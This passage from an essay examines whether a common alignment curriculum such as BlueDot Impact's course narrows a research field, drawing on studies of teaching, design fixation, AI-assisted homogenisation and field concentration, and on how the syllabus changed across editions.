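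A newcomer to alignment could similarly infer that agent foundations is probably not worth much if organisers who know the field left it out of a syllabus. Adults know that a short course can't cover everything, so their inference should be weaker. If organisers would include a promising approach only half the time, leaving an approach out would lower a 30 percent chance that it is promising to about 18 percent. Organisers could weaken the inference further by listing the promising approaches they had no room for.

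Preschoolers playing with a toy for two or three minutes differ greatly from adults taking a course, and later work suggests that the style of teaching matters. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* cites earlier evidence that a teacher can pass on knowledge through open-ended questions without inhibiting exploration. Small-group discussion with a facilitator may be closer to that approach than to the toy lesson. According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity*, children copy pointless steps more faithfully if the teacher says "this is how we do it" than if she says "this is how she always does it".

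Bonawitz and colleagues also note that their experimenter hid three of the four functions. If she had shown all four, the children would have learned more than they found on their own, and little would have been left to discover. They see more reason to let learners explore first when the teacher knows little or the subject is largely unexplored, and alignment fits that description better than most subjects do.

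### Examples and the variety of ideas

Adults also tend to stay close to an example they have seen, an effect known as design fixation. In 1991, Jansson and Smith asked people to solve engineering design problems and first showed half of them a picture of one solution. On all four problems, the designs from that half included features of the picture unusually often. *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, which describes the experiment, discusses whether the cause is unconscious conformity or only the probability of sampling some ideas before others. Both students and experienced designers fixate, so a course for mid-career engineers would not avoid the problem.

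Fixation can narrow the range of ideas without making them worse. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined 43 studies and found that people who had seen examples produced fewer categories of ideas and more ideas related to the examples, but their ideas were more novel. A common curriculum might likewise lead to more original work within interpretability and control while fewer people tried anything else. Someone who judged the course by its graduates' best papers would then miss the narrowing.

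*The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* (Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues, 2011) proposed that some examples restrict people's ideas while others stimulate them. If so, adding one reading on an unusual research direction to a syllabus could widen the range of approaches students consider more than adding a fifth reading on a familiar one.

Participants in these studies were adults, like the students on an alignment course, but they typically saw an example just before a single task. The studies can't show whether fixation lasts for months, or whether it affects the choice of a research problem as much as the design of a solution.

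### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that access to ideas from a language model improved the quality of individual stories but reduced the variety among them. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. One group worked alone, one could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, and one could ask for up to five ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

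Raters scored stories from the one-idea group 5.4 percent higher for novelty than stories by people who worked alone, and stories from the five-idea group 8.1 percent higher. Scores for usefulness, which meant how publishable the story was and how well it suited its readers, were 3.7 and 9.0 percent higher, respectively. Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, and those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

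But the stories in both AI groups were more alike. Doshi and Hauser turned each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how close that list was to the average for the other stories in its group. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five, or about a tenth of the full range among people who worked alone. The loss of variety was modest, and having several ideas from the same source did little to prevent it.

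Readers liked each story better, and the loss of variety appeared only when someone compared all the stories, so no writer could have noticed it from their own. Other researchers have found the same combination. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies in which essays by people added roughly two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as essays by GPT-4.

Two follow-ups suggest that the loss depends on how people get their ideas. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), researchers had a model generate 300 plots in the roles of ten characters. Writers given these plots produced stories about as varied as those written without AI. The paper attributes the earlier loss to giving everyone the same help, not to a limit of AI. Course organisers could similarly assign each discussion group different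 optional readings.

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) randomly assigned 285 students to three ways of writing 1,000-word stories with ChatGPT. When the AI came up with the idea, outlined the story and wrote it, and the student only approved the result, the stories covered a narrower range of genres and were more alike than when students came up with the idea and outline themselves. Total time was similar. Bonawitz and colleagues also suggest letting learners investigate before instruction, so a course might preserve more variety if participants wrote down their own approach to the problem before the first reading.

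Like the AI in these experiments, a syllabus gives everyone the same source, but course participants read arguments for and against the ideas and have months to develop their own. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing studies cover only a few fixed tasks, AI systems and groups of users, which is another reason not to apply their percentages to a research field.

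### Judges after two weeks of economics

The closest known comparison to an alignment course is a programme for US federal judges. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute ran two-week courses for judges in law and economics, which analyses legal rules by their costs, benefits and effects on incentives. The programme received funding from business and conservative foundations. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

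*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) measured how judges' decisions changed after they attended the course. It compared judges who attended in different years, because judges who never attended already differed from those who did. For example, suppose one judge attended in 1980 and a colleague on the same court attended in 1984. If the first judge's rate of votes against government agencies rose by 20 percentage points between 1979 and 1981, and the colleague's rose by 4, the estimated effect is 16 points.

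The comparison is fair if the year a judge attended was unrelated to other changes in the judge's views. For much of the period, the year was partly luck, because the course had more applicants than places and admitted them in order of application. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges who had attended heard a similar mix of cases to those who had not.

After the course, judges changed in several ways:

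- They used more of the language of economics in their written opinions, by about 0.3 standard deviations overall and about half a standard deviation before 1987. The difference faded in the long run.
- Appeals judges became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies.
- Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. Sentences also grew about 20 percent longer, although that estimate is less robust.

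The change in sentencing is surprising because criminal law was not a main topic of the course. Judges seem to have applied what they learned to cases their teachers had barely discussed. The rise in prison sentences was smaller for drug crimes and could have been due to chance. Ash and colleagues connect this smaller rise with the economist Milton Friedman, who taught on the course and argued for legalising drugs.

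The evidence has weaknesses. In most versions of the analysis, judges' votes on the agencies had begun to shift before they attended the course, although this early shift disappeared under several reasonable changes to the method. The effect on language also disappeared when Ash and colleagues expanded the comparison to include judges who never attended. They think those judges were learning economics elsewhere. If so, the course partly sped up a change that was already under way.

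Ash and colleagues also estimate how many judges the course persuaded. Before attending, judges cast conservative votes in 46 percent of economic cases, which leaves 54 percent that could change. The lowest estimate of the effect is 5 percentage points, or about 9 percent of that 54. That is close to earlier estimates of how far Fox News persuaded people to vote Republican.

A short course can therefore change the decisions of experienced professionals who volunteered for it. A course might affect newcomers to alignment more, because they have less experience to weigh against what they learn. But alignment courses present several ways of thinking, while the judges' course promoted one. Its organisers also kept sending the judges material and inviting them to events, so part of the effect may come from the contacts the judges made rather than from the two weeks of teaching.

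The study shows that judges' decisions moved in a common direction, but it does not show that the judiciary became less diverse. A course that spreads a minority approach can increase diversity at first. If 10 percent of judges use economic reasoning and the rest use one traditional method, the effective number of approaches is 1.22. This number rises to 1.92 at 40 percent and falls back to 1.22 only at 90 percent. An alignment course that taught agent foundations to half of its participants would probably also make the field more diverse.

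### Managers with business degrees

A business degree is much longer than an alignment course. Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, studied firms where a chief executive with a business degree replaced one without. Within five years, pay at these firms in the US fell by 6 percent compared with other firms, and the share of income going to workers fell by 5 percentage points. In Denmark, pay fell by 3 percent and workers' share by 3 points. Output, investment and employment did not grow faster, so the new managers don't seem to have been more productive.

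When foreign demand for a Danish firm's exports raised the value that each worker produced by 10 percent, managers without business degrees raised wages by 1.7 percent, while managers with business degrees didn't raise them. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to business schools teaching that a firm should serve its shareholders and cut unnecessary costs.

Firms might hire these managers because they already plan to cut wages, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked at cases where the previous chief executive had retired or died, and found similar results. That helps to show that the new manager caused the change, but people reluctant to share profits may also be more likely to study business. The 2022 version of *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* therefore studied Danish students whose role models had influenced their choice of degree, and concluded that the education itself had an effect.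 The 2025 version leaves most of this question to a companion paper.

Years of study and the career that follows give a business school far more influence than a free course could have, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to the effects of an alignment course. The study is more useful for showing how teaching can create demand for people with the same training. US boards with more MBA graduates among their directors were much more likely to appoint a chief executive with a business degree. If graduates of an alignment course become mentors and prefer applicants who think as they do, the course could affect hiring long after its syllabus has changed.

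### Cardiologists who moved

When doctors change workplaces, researchers can compare the habits they bring with those they adopt on arrival. Molitor (2018), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, followed US cardiologists who treated heart attacks. Some patients soon get cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries to find the blockage, while others get drugs first. Between 1998 and 2012, about 43 percent of patients had the procedure within two days, but the rate varied widely between regions.

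Of 19,945 cardiologists, 3,089 moved to another region. On average, their use of the procedure changed by about two-thirds of the difference between the old region's rate and the new one's. A doctor who moved from a region with a rate of 40 percent to one with a rate of 55 percent would use the procedure about 10 percentage points more often. The change came in the first year, and the doctors' rates got no closer to the local rate over the next seven years.

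This is hard to explain as gradual learning from new colleagues. Doctors who moved late in their careers also adapted about as much as those who moved early. The results changed little when Molitor looked only at hospitals equipped for the procedure, so missing equipment was not the main reason.

Doctors at the same hospital who had come from different regions still treated similar patients differently, and at least 17 percent of the difference between their old regions persisted. Molitor estimates that the workplace accounts for 60 to 80 percent of regional differences in treatment. The remaining 20 to 40 percent includes the doctor's personality and experience as well as training, so the effect of training alone could be much smaller.

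David Cutler and colleagues gave more weight to doctors' own beliefs in 2019, when they compared regional spending with the treatments that doctors and patients chose in hypothetical cases. They concluded that these beliefs explain much of the regional variation. Molitor's study has the advantage of following the same doctors as they move, but it covers a single decision in an emergency, when a doctor has little time to depart from local routine.

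### Weighing teaching against demand

Judges changed after a course, while cardiologists mostly adopted the practices of the place where they worked. One likely reason is that federal judges are appointed for life and have wide discretion. No employer can stop a judge from applying a new idea, but a new alignment researcher depends on a mentor or funder who wants the work done. New researchers are more like the cardiologists in this respect, and what mentors and funders want probably influences what they do in their first job more than teaching does.

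Newcomers to alignment differ from the cardiologists in how they choose a workplace. Before moving, cardiologists who went to regions with high rates had practiced much like those who went elsewhere, so they did not seem to pick a region for its style. Newcomers to alignment often choose a mentor for the research topic. A course could therefore influence their work by changing where they apply, even if they conform completely to the workplace once they arrive.

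Molitor's estimate also describes one doctor joining a group with different habits, whereas a common curriculum reaches many members of the group. Suppose that a researcher's practice is one-third their own inclination and two-thirds the average practice around them, and that a course raises the inclination to do interpretability by 15 points. If one person takes the course, their practice shifts by only 5 points. If everyone takes it, each person first shifts by 5 points. This raises the average around them, so they all shift by another two-thirds of 5, and so on until the total reaches 15.

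This assumes that people adapt to each other. If they adapt to something the course doesn't change, such as pay or the projects on offer, the shift stops at 5 points even when everyone has taken the course. Molitor's results can't show which assumption is better, because they group peers, incentives and hospital resources together as the workplace. In alignment, mentors and funders largely decide which projects are on offer, so a new course would probably have a small effect until its graduates became mentors and funders. By then, researchers who looked only at hiring would attribute the narrowing to demand, even though it had started with teaching.

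## Concentration of research in economics, biomedicine and machine learning

If a common curriculum narrows a field, the effect should be visible in disciplines that have trained people uniformly for decades. Researchers have measured how concentrated economics, biomedicine and machine learning have become on a few journals, people or methods. None of these researchers set out to test the effect of a curriculum, so the relevance of their findings depends on what they counted and which causes their methods could detect.

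### Economics and its common core

Economics probably has the most uniform graduate training of the three. Doctoral students at most large American departments spend their first year on microeconomics, macroeconomics and econometrics, the field's statistical methods. For *The Making of an Economist* (1987), David Colander and Arjo Klamer asked more than 200 students at six leading departments what makes a student successful. Fifty-seven percent said excellence in mathematics was very important, and 3 percent said the same of a thorough knowledge of the economy. When Colander repeated the survey in 2005, the figures were 30 and 9 percent. The share who considered being good at empirical research very important had risen from 16 to 30 percent.

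The surveys record what students thought the profession rewarded. They can't show whether students learned this from their courses or already believed it when they were admitted. Students who take the same core subjects can still disagree. In 1987, students at Chicago had very different views on economic policy from those at Harvard and MIT, although the differences between departments had shrunk by 2005.

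Economists also face uniform rewards after they graduate. In *Publishing and Promotion in Economics* (2020), James Heckman and Sidharth Moktan followed people hired by the top 35 American departments. Among economists with similar records in other journals, those with one paper in the five most prestigious journals received tenure at a rate 90 percent higher than those with none, and those with three at a rate 370 percent higher. Papers in those journals may be better, which would explain part of the difference. Heckman and Moktan counted publications and promotions, not topics, so they measured the pressure to please a few editors but not how narrow the research became.

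Lee, Pham and Gu (2013) studied how such pressure affected heterodox economists, such as Marxians and post-Keynesians, in Britain, where the government graded departments' research and funded them accordingly. They argue that the graders, mostly mainstream economists, relied on a list of mainstream journals, so departments hired people who published in those journals and heterodox economists gradually disappeared from most departments. This is a plausible account of how demand from employers could narrow a field, but it covers only one country and doesn't compare it with a similar country that lacked the grading system. Counting only economists in economics departments would also miss anyone who moved to a business school and continued the same research.

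Joshua Angrist and colleagues viewed economics more favourably in *Inside Job or Deep Impact?* (2020). They counted how often papers in other disciplines cited economics journals, and used machine learning to separate theoretical from empirical papers. Citations from other disciplines had clearly risen, largely because those disciplines cited more empirical work. Economists were also citing other social sciences more often. Economics students took a common core throughout this period, so it did not prevent economists from changing how they worked or from borrowing ideas.

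Still, a field can change direction without becoming more diverse. If it goes from 70 percent theory and 30 percent empirical work to the reverse, its effective number of approaches stays at 1.72. So economics could have become more useful to other disciplines while British departments were losing their heterodox economists.

### Biomedicine after the death of a star

The best evidence about causes comes from biomedicine, because the early death of a leading scientist changes a subfield for reasons unrelated to its ideas. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. It compared 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently published with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had not died.

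After a star's death, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Co-authors had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so the total number of papers rose by about 5 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

Most of the additional papers became influential. The table gives the change in the number of papers by people who had never worked with the star, grouped by how many citations each paper eventually received.

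| Citation rank among papers from the same year | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

Most of this growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its central questions but drew on different literature. The number of papers citing no earlier work in the subfield rose by about 14 percent, while the number citing such work did not increase. The newcomers rarely overturned the subfield's accepted views.

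The two groups of subfields had followed similar paths until the star died, so the death very probably caused the change. The reason outsiders had stayed away is less clear. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals, so hardly any could have blocked rivals directly. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge somebody so eminent. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 percent in the subfields of the more heavily cited stars, compared with about 4 percent in the others.

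Outsiders also seemed to enter less often when a subfield's papers were very similar, when its members often wrote together, or when the star's collaborators held influential positions. These are correlations, and several of the differences could be due to chance.

The outsiders did not publish more in total. Their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere, so the subfield gained fresh ideas while other subfields lost some research. It is unknown whether biomedicine as a whole benefited. The stars had also contributed a great deal over their careers, and their net effect on their subfields was probably good.

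### Shared authors, methods and references

Concentration may also make published findings less reliable. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) compared claims that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity with a large set of experiments performed by robots. They counted a claim as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction, which would happen by chance about half the time.

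For 2,493 claims supported by more than one paper, the researchers measured how much the papers overlapped in authors, methods and references. The odds of replication were about six times as high for claims whose papers had the most independent authors as for claims whose papers had the least independent authors. The ratios for methods and references were similar, at 6.3 and 5.5. If the least independent claims replicated half the time, the most independent ones would replicate about 86 percent of the time.

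Papers that shared authors also agreed more often, in 98.9 percent of pairs compared with 88.9 percent for papers by separate teams, but their agreement was weaker evidence. When a few people dominated the research on a claim, even a widely supported claim had a predicted chance of replication close to that of a claim from a single paper. The formula for correlated errors likewise implies that ten papers provide little more evidence than one if the correlation is near 1.

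In these data, shared methods and references are the closest equivalent to a common reading list. But when Danchev and colleagues combined all their measures in one model, the amount of support and the dominance of a few authors explained most of the variation, and shared references added little. The data therefore don't show that common reading alone makes results unreliable. Robust effects may also attract more independent teams, although the study adjusted for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions.

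### The range of topics in AI research

In machine learning, the main question is whether deep learning has crowded out other methods. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, which learn patterns from large amounts of data. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, searched an archive of 1.84 million preprints for AI papers. They used an algorithm to group words that tend to occur together into topics, kept 557 of the topics, and measured in several ways how widely the papers were spread across them.

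One of their measures is the sum of squared shares, from which the effective number of approaches is calculated. Another, the Rao-Stirling index, also takes account of how different the topics are:

D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum runs over all pairs, counted in both orders. With shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent and a distance of 1 between any two topics, D is 0.625. If the two smaller topics are closely related, with a distance of 0.2, D falls to 0.525. The index partly solves the problem of arbitrary categories, because splitting one topic into two nearly identical ones hardly changes D.

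By both measures, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and then stopped rising from about 2017. A third measure, which adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each has, levelled off earlier. The results were mostly similar when the team used another topic algorithm, a broader definition of AI, or the same number of papers from each year, though some versions showed a decline. The data, which end in 2020, are therefore stronger evidence of stagnation than of a decline. The diversity of topics could also rise while the diversity of methods fell, for example if deep learning spread into medicine, robotics and translation.

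In repeated samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies covered a narrower range than other research on every measure. Companies concentrated on areas such as computer vision, language, advertising and the hardware for deep learning, while other institutions did relatively more work on health, ethics and older methods. The difference was less certain when Klinger and colleagues compared individual organisations and adjusted for size. Only five of 18 versions of the analysis showed a clear gap, though companies were narrower in all five. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, but these estimates are very imprecise.

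Individual organisations generally became more diverse over time, even though the field did not. Suppose one laboratory works only on vision and another only on language. If both later divide their time equally between the two, each becomes more diverse, but the field still has the same two approaches. Someone who judged a field by the variety inside its leading laboratories could therefore miss that the laboratories were becoming more alike.

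### How deep learning became dominant

Klinger and colleagues described a trend without testing its causes. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) used interviews, archives and publication counts to explain how AI research came to depend on one method. Until the late 1980s, researchers pursued many theories of intelligence with generous public money and little agreement about what counted as progress. When the results disappointed funders, the US government promoted benchmarks, which are shared sets of test examples that let anyone compare the accuracy of their methods.

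At first, machine learning had both benchmarks and a variety of methods. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were all fairly competitive, and each had periods of popularity. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image recognition contest with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below its rivals'. Its design was close to that of a network from 1989, but graphics chips allowed its builders to make it far larger, with 60 million adjustable values instead of 10,000. Publications on neural networks grew very rapidly from 2013, while those on other methods stayed roughly level, so their share of the field shrank.

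Koch and Peterson give several reasons why researchers converged. If a paper has to beat the best score, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the method that achieved it. Deep learning also gained more than its rivals from bigger data sets and faster chips. Large technology companies had both, and their researchers told the interviewers that scaling up was a more dependable investment than looking for a new idea.

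Benchmarks alone can't explain the change, because researchers used them for some 25 years while several methods flourished. They seem to have narrowed the field only once hardware and data gave one method a lasting advantage. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes the relationship between benchmarks and large networks as a symbiosis. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and the networks are so hard to understand that it is difficult to judge them by anything else. Because there is only one history to study, nobody can say how much would have changed without benchmarks, or how much of the convergence was a sensible response to a better method.

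The case for convergence is strong. Koch and Peterson themselves conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress after, and largely because, it adopted narrow goals set from outside. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls the deep learning revolution a triumph for benchmarking. Koch and Peterson's history ends in 2021, and the progress of language models since then makes the gains look even larger. Some researchers remain critical. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above scores, points out that whether a model appears superior often depends on which test set researchers choose.

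Neural networks were once outside the mainstream. Most researchers had abandoned them for years before a revival in the 1980s, and they fell out of favour again in the early 2000s because they were slow and hard to train. A small group kept working on them until the hardware improved. The field benefited from concentrating on neural networks once they worked well, but it also benefited from this group's earlier work on them.

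### Newer evidence on machine learning

Studies published in 2026 suggest that AI research has since become concentrated on language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks the topics of papers at five AI venues from 2017 to 2025. At ACL, a leading conference on language processing, papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 445 in 2025. The number of papers on many older, more specialised topics stayed level, so their share fell. New subtopics also appeared within language model research, such as systems that look up documents before they answer. Whether these count as added diversity depends on how finely one divides the categories.

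*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorted 150 AI topics into rising, stable and declining groups, and suggested that deep learning may have overshadowed other work. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that computer science papers had become more alike as the field concentrated on deep learning and generative AI.

Deep learning is also spreading to other sciences. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that the use of deep learning has grown faster than total scientific output since 2015, while the use of linear and logistic regression has stagnated or grown more slowly than the fields that use them. Researchers use regression largely to work out how one thing depends on another, so its relative decline may also change which questions they ask.

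### Field size and AI tools

Growth alone may also make a field more concentrated. Chu and Evans, in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), examined citations among about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to already famous papers, and the list of the most-cited papers changed less. New papers rarely became highly cited or displaced earlier work. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read fall back on work they already know, so promising new ideas don't get enough attention.

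However, the effect of a field's growth is hard to separate from the effect of its age. In their supplement, Chu and Evans say they can't rule out that the passage of time drives both growth and the concentration of citations. A young field might explore several directions, find a productive one, and then attract more people because of it, so that agreement causes growth rather than the reverse. Citations also measure attention, and researchers who cite the same classic paper may be working on very different things. But if field size is a cause, a rapidly growing field such as alignment could settle on a fixed list of important papers even if no course assigned them.

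Shared tools can have a similar effect. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers used a language model to identify 310,957 papers that used AI methods, from older statistical learning to today's chatbots. Another model turned each paper into a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The researchers measured the diameter of the region covered by random batches of papers.

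The region was 4.63 percent smaller for papers that used AI than for those that did not. It was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. As in Doshi and Hauser's experiment with AI-assisted stories, individuals benefited while the collection as a whole became less varied.

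Hao and colleagues found that data availability was a major influence on where scientists used AI, while a topic's funding and earlier impact had almost no relation to its use. Scientists apparently went to topics where the tools worked. Papers that built on the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite each other, so researchers gathered around popular results without engaging much with one another's work.

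The study does not establish that AI tools caused the difference, because scientists who like data-rich topics may also adopt AI sooner. It also does not show that science as a whole has narrowed, because it compared two groups of papers and did not measure the whole literature over time. AI papers were only 0.75 percent of the total, and adding a narrow group of papers to a broad literature need not reduce what the literature covers.

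*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* measures the diversity of research topics in recent years and finds little change. In physics and mathematics, it has been almost flat since 2022. In the health and life sciences it seemed to fall, but most of the fall disappeared after the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, such as those required by the format of a paper. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that papers written with a language model's help each covered fewer topics and read more like the rest of their field, but warns that a paper can use conventional language and still contain a new method. Measures based on text may therefore count similar writing as similar research. The studies of AI research could have the same error, because they also identify papers' topics from their wording.

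### Whether a shared syllabus was the cause

A field can become concentrated without a shared syllabus. When a star scientist died, outsiders began to publish in the subfield although their education had not changed, so something other than training must have kept them away before. The courses of 2012 can hardly have started the rush into deep learning either, since neural networks had been out of fashion for much of the previous decade.

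Teaching may have helped deep learning spread afterwards. In Klinger and colleagues' data, 60 percent of all AI papers appeared after 2018, so many authors were probably newcomers who had learned deep learning first. The number of papers on other methods stayed level, so established researchers may not have switched, and most of the growth may have come from people who had never used anything else. Nobody has separated the effect of what these newcomers were taught from the effects of what employers wanted and how well the methods worked.

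There is also no evidence that a shared syllabus is enough to narrow a field. Economists had a common core and still turned towards empirical work, and the way the government funded departments explains the loss of heterodox posts in Britain more directly than teaching does. But economics might have been more varied with a less uniform core. To find out, researchers could compare departments that reformed their first-year courses in different years, much as Ash and colleagues compared judges who attended an economics course at different times. That course changed the judges' decisions, so it would be wrong to conclude from the history of economics that teaching has no effect.

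The work on star scientists also fits March's warning that recruits help an organisation less when they already share its views. The outsiders in the star scientist study seem to have been useful partly because they had read different things.

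## What the alignment courses have taught, edition by edition

Most old syllabuses of the largest alignment course are still online, so anyone can check which approaches its organisers added and dropped. The course began in Cambridge in 2021 as AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as people can. The same team has run the course under the name BlueDot Impact since the 2023 round, according to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*.

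### From a reading group to a course

In 2020, people who wanted to learn about alignment were usually told either to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to a researcher. The forum's posts were in no useful order, and beginners could not easily tell an important one from a half-formed idea. Conversations took up researchers' time and favoured people confident enough to ask basic questions.

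Jamie Bernardi, later a co-founder of BlueDot Impact, ran a reading group in Cambridge on technical AI safety papers. Many newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not return, while experienced members kept explaining the same ideas. Dewi Erwan, another co-founder, decided to fix this with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, who wrote a syllabus. In the first round, from January to March 2021, Ngo and the researcher Evan Hubinger each taught five leaders of local AI safety groups so that those leaders could run later rounds.

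Erwan opened the second round to online applicants during the pandemic. He expected about 50 and got between 230 and 268, depending on the account. The organisers accepted 168. Afterwards, a few participants said the readings felt philosophical or abstract and asked for more about current machine learning. Later editions included more of it, though the organisers may have had reasons other than this feedback.

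### What entered and what left

The first three weeks of Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, in the version archived in 2022, covered why advanced AI might be dangerous. The next three covered methods, and the seventh covered agent foundations, governance and careers. The table shows how much of the course each subject took up in four editions, and the required reading time where the organisers or a facilitator gave it.

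| Subject | 2022 | 2023 | June 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 1 week (70 min) | part of a week | 1 session | part of a unit |
| Scalable oversight | 1 week (110 min) | 2 weeks (200 min) | 1 session | no unit of its own |
| Interpretability | 1 week (95 min) | 1 week (100 min) | 1 session (120 min) | 1 unit (95 min) |
| Evaluations | – | – | part of a session | 1 unit |
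| AI control | – | – | part of a session | part of a unit |
| Agent foundations | part of a week (25–30 min) | optional week (100 min) | – | – |
| Governance | part of a week (50 min) | default week (80 min) | 1 session | – |

Only interpretability had its own week or unit in all four editions, and giving it one was fairly new in 2022. The sixth week of the earlier edition described in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* was titled "Other paradigms for safety work".

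Like agent foundations, scalable oversight has become less prominent in the courses. Some of its methods break a hard task into parts that people can check. In 2022, Ngo described these methods as the most prominent research directions in the field, and in 2023 they filled most of two weeks. BlueDot's current course still covers scalable oversight, but not in a separate unit.

In March 2024, BlueDot Impact's alignment course covered control in its governance session. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) explains that the organisers then created a session on control, adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them) and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model). They wanted to make the governance session less crowded, and they noted that researchers were actively working on robustness and unlearning and that participants had asked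 about them.

These are sensible reasons, but they favour approaches that are already popular. An approach with five researchers is unlikely to look like an active research agenda, and newcomers who have never heard of it won't ask for it. If the course then supplies recruits only to the approaches it teaches, small approaches will be even less likely to grow.

By 2025, BlueDot was running its current course, *Technical AI Safety*. The 2026 outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* divides the time fairly evenly: 205 minutes on training safer models, 160 on evaluations, 155 on understanding AI and 160 on minimising harm, if participants study one company's safety tests. If each unit counts as one approach, the effective number of approaches is 3.9. The same calculation gives 3.4 for 2022, with 70 minutes on human feedback, 110 on scalable oversight, 95 on interpretability and 25 on agent foundations.

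The course became more diverse by this measure, even though agent foundations disappeared from it. The comparison is rough because the 2026 units combine several approaches and their times include exercises.

### The removal of agent foundations

In 2022, Ngo assigned an introduction to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and one of three short posts on related work. These made up about 4 percent of the required reading in the seven main weeks. Ngo also warned that researchers disagreed about how relevant agent foundations was to deep learning systems.

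The 2023 edition had a full unit on the subject. BlueDot Impact's *Resources* page for that unit lists seven required readings, including introductions to decision theory and to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no computer could run. Ngo had previously listed one of the seven readings, on cooperation between AI systems, under governance, so some of the growth came from relabelling.

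However, groups studied this unit only if they chose it over governance. Reynolds, a facilitator, preferred governance but reports in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* that the group chose agent foundations. Based on the times in these notes, agent foundations made up about 15 percent of that group's reading. Groups that kept the default unit read nothing on agent foundations.

The next edition dropped the unit on agent foundations. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* for March 2024 has seven taught sessions, none on agent foundations, and neither the June 2024 course nor the 2026 one had a unit on it. A sequel course, Alignment 201, offered the subject as an optional track. According to BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7*, the track's four required readings took almost three hours.

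On a page about what its 2024 course left out, BlueDot Impact said it omitted agent foundations because an eight-week part-time course cannot cover everything. It described agent foundations as in some ways the basic science of alignment, and conceded that future AI may not use the technology that most of the course is about. One outside defender of the decision thought that agent foundations is less urgent if advanced AI is coming soon, that most beginners would gain little from it, and that a week that leaves people wondering why they are studying something is a bad experience.

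None of these arguments is that the research had been tried and failed. Lack of time explains why BlueDot had to leave something out, but not why it left out agent foundations. When the organisers added a session in June 2024, they used it for robustness, unlearning and control.

The same page also lists shard theory (which explains a model's behaviour by many context-dependent drives instead of one goal), cooperation between AI systems, and model organisms among the omissions. An omitted approach can return, as model organisms did in 2026, when a reading on them was required. The page may also help by telling newcomers that the syllabus is incomplete, but few of them may see such a list. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, found that any given optional resource was rarely read by more than 20 participants.

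### New readings on the same subject

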